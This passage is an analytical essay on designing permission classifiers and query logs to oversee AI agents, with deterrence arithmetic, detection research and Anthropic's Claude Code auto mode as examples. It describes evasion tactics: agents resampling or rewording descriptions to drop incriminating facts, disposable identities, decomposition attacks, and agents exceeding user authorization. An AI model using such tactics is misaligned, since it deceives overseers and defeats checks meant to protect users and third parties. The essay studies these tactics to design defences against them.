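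### Rulings that cover only the stated facts

When an institution can't verify a description beforehand, it can limit its approval to the stated facts and void the approval if they prove false or incomplete, as the IRS does with letter rulings. If the approval lists those facts, including that nobody outside the company asked for the change, the wholesaler knows what the classifier approved and an auditor knows what to check.

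Voiding the approval is a weak deterrent on its own. If the association audits 2% of approvals, a retailer that lied keeps the benefit 98% of the time, and when an audit catches it, it only loses something it should never have had. Deterrence requires a further penalty. For an agent that cares only about money, it must satisfy

a · P > G

where a is the probability that an audit uncovers the misdescription, P is the penalty and G is the gain from approval. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues' model, a · P is the cost that audits add to a false description that would otherwise be free.

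If a member gains $1,000 by deceit and has a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $50,000 to deter it. If auditors find the truth only half the time, because officials can telephone, the penalty must exceed $100,000. Auditing ten times as many approvals would lower that figure to $10,000, but if each audit costs $500, the average cost per approval would rise from $10 to $100. Large, rare penalties therefore cost the association less than frequent audits, but they are harsher on honest members. A retailer that overlooked an e-mail from the official could lose $100,000 over a $1,000 contract, so auditors would need to distinguish carelessness from deceit.

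The formula also assumes that the offender can pay. A software agent normally owns nothing, and its operator may be a company with little money. If the most it can lose is W, the condition becomes

a · min(P, W) > G

A company with $10,000 can lose at most $10,000, even if the penalty is $50,000. At a 2% chance of discovery, its expected loss is $200, which doesn't deter it from seeking a $1,000 gain. To deter it, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 10%. If the company has less than $1,000, no amount of auditing can deter it.

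The association could make the retailer liable for what its agent writes, which works if the retailer has assets. It could also demand a deposit before ruling. At 5% interest, tying up $50,000 for a year costs $2,500, more than the approval is worth, so an honest retailer would post the deposit only if it covered many queries. But a shared deposit deters less. An agent that misdescribes ten acts, each with a 2% chance of discovery, has about an 18% chance of losing the deposit. Its expected loss is about $9,100, which is less than the $10,000 it gains.

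Excluding an offender from future rulings requires no assets, and the threat is strong if the retailer needs the association's approval to keep its customers. The threat fails if the same operator can return with a new agent under another name.

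## Logging queries, limiting them and making rulings final

The association can exclude an operator, or hold it to an earlier refusal, only if it recognises the operator when it returns. A query log makes this possible if the association can tell which entries came from the same operator. Query limits, rising fees and binding rulings also depend on being able to link entries this way.

### What a query log records

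Suppose the classifier refuses the purchasing agent's first two drafts, which mention the official, and approves a third that mentions only the late deliveries. For each query, the log would store the time, the retailer's identity, the supply contract number, the full description, the ruling, any vote count, and the version of the model and its instructions.

The contract number is the most reliable way to link the queries. If all three carry the same number, a simple lookup finds them, however much the wording has changed. The agent might omit the number or enter a false one, so the association should require it and make each approval valid only for the contract it names. Some acts, such as deciding not to invite a supplier to bid, have no contract number.

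Matching by party would find those queries too, but it would also link many unrelated ones, because a large retailer may ask about thousands of suppliers. Software can narrow the search by comparing meanings. It converts each description into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and measures the distance between encodings, which is small when the meanings are similar.

But two texts can be similar without being about the same act. The agent's third description is probably more like an honest retailer's question about another late supplier than like the agent's own first draft. False matches also become more likely as a query is compared with more entries. If two unrelated descriptions have a 0.1% chance of matching, a query compared with 1,000 unrelated entries has a 63% chance of at least one false match. Comparing it with only 50 entries about the same supplier lowers that to about 5%.

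Wrongly linking queries about different acts can seriously harm an honest agent. If the software attaches two refusals for another act to the agent's approval, the wholesaler from the earlier example would put the chance that the approved act is forbidden at 68%. So when queries match only in meaning, the association should ask the agent whether they concern the same act before it counts the refusals.

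### Detecting a search from its pattern

Researchers developed logs of this kind for image classifiers. An attacker can make such a classifier mislabel a picture by repeatedly altering it slightly and checking the label. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for that process instead of judging each image alone. The researchers' software stored encodings of each user's recent images and measured the average distance from a new image to its 50 nearest neighbors in that history. If the distance fell below a threshold, the software flagged the query and the operator could cancel the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order.

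Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they triggered 288 and 6,377 detections on average. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one mislabeled image. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that attackers later weakened such detectors by adapting to them.

The two image attacks were easy to notice because they took about 14,700 and 325,000 queries on average. An agent seeking a ruling may need only a few. The 2019 detector can't flag anyone before the fiftieth query, and by then an agent resampling with a 5% chance of approval per query would have a 92% chance of at least one approval. Comparing each query with its three nearest neighbors would catch shorter searches, but it would probably flag more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes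 that similarity-based detectors may flag a harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. A retailer that checks the same routine clause in 200 contracts would produce the same pattern.

Another detector described there looks for accounts that send many images to which the classifier gives two labels almost equal probability. An association could likewise look for parties whose queries often split the classifier's vote. Honest agents also ask about unclear cases, so frequent split votes would justify reading the record but not punishing anyone.

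Language models can now judge what a series of queries is for, not just how similar the queries are. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied users who split a harmful task into requests that look innocent one at a time. Their defense stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model read them together. Its score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful user as more suspicious than a random innocent one, so guessing would score 50%. Adding the stored requests raised the score from 71% to 86% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 76% to 79% for a smaller model trained for the task. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's traffic.

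A permission log is easier to check in one respect, because the agent has to name the supplier it wants to drop. The classifier can compare drafts about that supplier without inferring a hidden purpose from scattered requests.

### Who may read the log

Members of a trade association are often competitors, and their descriptions may reveal what they pay, which contracts are in trouble and whom they plan to drop. The association can protect these secrets by showing each reader only what that reader needs.

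| Item in the log | Classifier reading a later draft | Wholesaler deciding whether to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's identity | No | Yes |
| Earlier descriptions | Yes | No |
| Earlier rulings and vote counts | No | Yes |
| Facts that an approval depends on | Yes | Yes, without prices or suppliers' names |

The classifier needs the earlier descriptions to detect that the latest one no longer mentions the official. It probably shouldn't see the earlier rulings, because it might repeat a refusal that was based on a misreading. Without the rulings, it could still infer that the earlier descriptions were refused, but not why.

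The association could also store less. Chen and colleagues kept encodings instead of images, partly to protect users' privacy, and only for a limited period. An encoding isn't enough for a permission log, because a reviewer has to read the first draft to see what the third one omits. The retailer could instead keep the text while the association stored a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that the retailer had handed over the original, but the classifier couldn't compare a new draft with a hash.

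A neutral third party could hold the text instead. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose such "data escrows" for information about agents and the people behind them, which would be disclosed through legal process if an agent caused harm. A permission log would need a looser condition, because the classifier must receive the earlier drafts before any harm occurs.

### Allowing one more query

With a log, the association can limit how many times an agent may ask about one act. If each ruling has an independent 5% chance of being wrong and one approval is enough, then after N queries the classifier will have refused 0.05^N of permitted acts every time and approved 1 − 0.95^N of forbidden ones at least once. For two queries, the rates are 0.25% and 9.75%, the same as when approval of either of two versions of a description is enough.

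Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many permitted and forbidden acts agents submit. The table is based on the assumptions that agents submit 1,000 acts, 100 of them forbidden, and that every refused agent uses all its queries.

| Queries allowed | Permitted acts wrongly refused | Forbidden acts wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 14.3 |

The second query prevents about 43 wrong refusals and adds about 5 wrong approvals, so it is worthwhile if a wrong approval does less than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. The third prevents only 2 wrong refusals and adds 4.5 wrong approvals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does more than twice as much harm as a wrong approval. In the wholesaler's case, a wrong approval costs $20,000 and a wrong refusal $1,000. That is a ratio of 20 to 1, so even a second query isn't worthwhile.

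An appeal can work better than a second query because the reviewer has more information. The agent would have to say what the classifier got wrong, and a different model or a person would read every draft, the vote counts and any records. If this reviewer upholds 10% of mistaken refusals and overturns 1% of correct ones, wrong refusals fall from 45 to 4.5 and wrong approvals rise only from 5 to about 6, which the wholesaler would accept.

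Those error rates are invented, and a reviewer that reads only the same selective description won't achieve them.

### A permission classifier in use

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. The software removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes the results of earlier commands because they may contain hostile instructions. Removing this text wouldn't suit a rule that depends on motive.

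When the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the process if no user is there. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 14% in three attempts and 64% in 20, so the limit of three is much stricter. According to Anthropic's documentation, explicit rules that forbid an action or require asking the user take effect before the classifier does. Repeated queries to the classifier can't change the result of such a rule.

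Anthropic also measured the effect of a second review that resembles an appeal. A fast filter checks each action first, and the same model then reasons at length about anything the filter blocked. On 10,000 real actions, the second review reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what its user had authorized, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data, that share rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

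The second look allowed about 11% of the correctly blocked actions in the small real sample and 4% in the artificial one. At those rates, a reviewer in the earlier example would raise the number of wrongly approved actions from 5 to between 9 and 16. The second look used more reasoning but no new evidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

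Referring hard cases to people has limits too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine permission requests. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and testers in a practice environment may be less careful than people protecting their own work. But the testers did worse as sessions grew longer, which suggests that an institution should refer cases to people sparingly. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they may consider rarer and more important questions more carefully.

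### Charging for queries

An association could also discourage repetition with a fee. If approval is worth G to the agent and each query has probability p of success, another query is worth pG on average. Resampling therefore pays as long as

p · G > c

where c is the fee. With p = 0.05 and G = $1,000, the fee has to exceed $50.

A slightly lower fee may not reduce the number of approvals. At $40, the agent gains $10 on average from each query, and a refusal doesn't change that average, so it keeps asking. On average, it needs 20 queries and spends $800 to gain $1,000. The association collects more money but still approves the forbidden act, unless the agent runs out of funds.

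A fee of $51 would stop this agent before its first query. An honest agent with p = 0.95 would pay about $54 on average, since it sometimes has to ask twice. The retailer could accept that for a $1,000 contract, but it would drop a permitted plan worth $40 or carry it out without a ruling. The association could return the revenue to its members as lower dues, but the fee would still deter some honest queries.

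Changing when agents pay can lower the cost to honest ones considerably.

| Fee | Agent with a forbidden act, p = 0.05 | Average cost to an honest agent, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 per query | Asks until it gets approval | $42 |
| $51 per query | Doesn't ask | $54 |
| $1 for the first query, $60 for each later one about the same act | Asks once and has a 5% chance | $4 |
| $53, refunded on approval | Doesn't ask | $3 |

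The refund looks best in the table, but it has two drawbacks. The association would earn money only from refusals, which gives it a reason to refuse. A retailer that sincerely asked about a doubtful plan, got a correct refusal and obeyed it would also pay $53, though an institution should want such questions. Rising fees avoid that second problem by keeping the first question cheap, and they could be combined with a refund for successful appeals. If a reviewer overturns only 1% of correct refusals, a refundable appeal fee of just over $10 is enough to deter a retailer from appealing one when winning would be worth $1,000.

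All these amounts depend on p and G. For a close case with p = 0.6, a flat fee would have to exceed $600, which would also take most of an honest agent's gain. Revision causes a similar problem, because an agent that finds wording with a 25% chance of success will pay up to $250 to submit it. The association also has to learn G from an agent that would like to understate it, so it could make each approval valid only up to the contract value the agent declared.

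### Limits when identities are cheap

Rising fees and query limits fail if an agent can return under a new identity. Suppose the association allows three queries per agent, which gives a forbidden act with p = 0.05 a 14% chance of approval. Each new identity brings three more queries. If approval under any identity is worth $1,000, the operator will keep buying identities as long as each costs less than about $143, and if identities are free, the limit has no effect.

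Attackers on image classifiers could exploit this too. The 2019 detector cleared its history after each detection, and *Blacklight* (2020) found that it caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could defeat it. The problem is harder with AI agents because they can copy themselves, split and merge. *How to Count AIs* points this out and adds that what looks like one agent may be many instances running on several models. A limit for each agent would give every copy its own allowance.

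Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested how well history-based defenses work when a service can't connect an attacker's identities. Like Brown and colleagues, they studied harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking requests, using 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. A defense was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defenses either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defenses, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

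Sun and colleagues also prove that better analysis of the requests can't solve the problem. Three strangers may each want one piece of information for their own reasons, or one person may be using three names. If the service receives the same requests in both cases, any defense that relies on those requests must treat the two cases alike. The fact that a request comes from a newcomer is useful evidence only when innocent users tend to have established identities, and it stops being useful if attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. The researchers conclude that a defense also needs something else, such as reliable links between identities, obstacles to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

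Unlike information, an approval is useful only if other members accept it, so an association can make each approval valid for one named retailer and one contract. A retailer that gets a lucky approval under a disposable name then can't use it. If it resubmits the same description under its real name, it still has a 5% chance of approval.

The agent could still use disposable names for adaptive search, testing wordings until it found one with a high approval rate and then submitting it once under the retailer's name. The log would show only one query under that name, as it would if the agent had practised on a private model.

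Registration could make disposable names harder to get by tying every agent to a person or company. In the system Hadfield and colleagues describe, a third-party registry gives each agent an identifier that, like a license plate, doesn't reveal who is responsible for the agent but lets others ask the registry to trace it. The system would also have to record when agents fork, clone or merge. An association could then count queries separately for each act a company asks about, so that copying an agent wouldn't bring more queries and a company with thousands of suppliers wouldn't run out.

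The proposal makes checking an identifier optional, but a classifier with query limits would have to require it. The identifiers are also "pairwise", which suggests that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. That protects privacy but would need adjusting too, because the operators of two classifiers couldn't tell that the same retailer had queried both unless the registry helped.

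Registration also makes exclusion a more serious threat. Hadfield argues that if the law required businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, revoking the registration would quickly end the agent's economic value. She notes that a private registry can govern only its own members and the parties to a transaction. A trade association's registry would therefore do little for a supplier outside it.

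The company responsible for an agent may itself be disposable. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, models agent registration on corporate law, including "veil-piercing", in which a court makes a company's owners answer for what the company did. If an association knew who owned each company, it could similarly combine the query counts of companies under common ownership. Existing duties are much narrower. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the European Union's registration requirement as covering only providers of certain high-risk systems.

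### Making the first ruling binding

When rulings are final, an agent can reopen one only on stated grounds. If the log correctly links queries about the same act, a forbidden act with p = 0.05 then has a 5% chance of approval, instead of 64% over 20 tries. The association could still allow one appeal and answer questions about what the rule means.

The agent will then look for grounds to reopen. It could hold back a favorable fact to have something "new" to offer after a refusal. The association could require evidence that the fact arose later or that the agent couldn't reasonably have known it. It could also charge a fee to reopen a case over a fact the agent forgot. The reviewer should read the whole record again, including the official's message in the first draft.

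The agent could also claim, sometimes correctly, that it is asking about a different act. If the retailer decides to keep the supplier and invite rival bids when the contract ends, the new plan deserves a new ruling. But if the retailer still plans to exclude the supplier because the official asked, the reason for the first refusal still applies and the ruling should stand.

A new version of the model shouldn't by itself be grounds for asking again, because it doesn't change the rule. The association can announce when it has changed the rule. If the provider updated the classifier every month and refused agents could ask again after each update, an act with a 5% chance of approval per request would have a 46% chance of being approved within a year, assuming independent errors.

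Even when the ruling on each act is final, two retailers with the same facts can get different rulings unless the association also decides similar cases alike. Before it rules, the classifier could look up the closest earlier cases and either follow them or identify the fact that makes the new case different. This would make rulings easier to predict, but it carries a risk seen in Anthropic's system, where the classifier sometimes took the approval of one action as permission for a similar one that the user hadn't authorized.

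The main objection to making rulings final is that it preserves early mistakes. Suppose 1,000 acts fall into 50 groups of 20 similar acts. If the classifier rules on each act separately and errs 5% of the time, about 50 rulings will be wrong, scattered across the groups. If the first ruling in each group binds the rest, the expected number of wrong rulings is still 50, but they fill two or three whole groups. Agents will notice a group that the classifier wrongly approves and describe their plans to fit it, so that group will grow.

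Binding rulings make it practical to decide the first case carefully. A human jury couldn't hear 1,000 cases, but it might hear 50, one from each group of 20. If it erred 1% of the time, the expected number of wrong rulings across all 1,000 cases would fall from 50 to 10. A mistake that affects a whole group is also easier to find than 20 scattered ones, and one decision can correct it for all later cases. Retailers that described their plans truthfully could keep the approvals they had already relied on.

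This reply works only if someone challenges the mistakes. Agents will appeal against wrong refusals but not wrong approvals, and the people whom an approval harms may never hear of it. If the association relied only on appeals, it would correct the rulings that were too strict and keep those that were too lenient. It would have to review approvals itself, perhaps in a random sample. If 5% of approvals were based on a mistaken precedent, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake.
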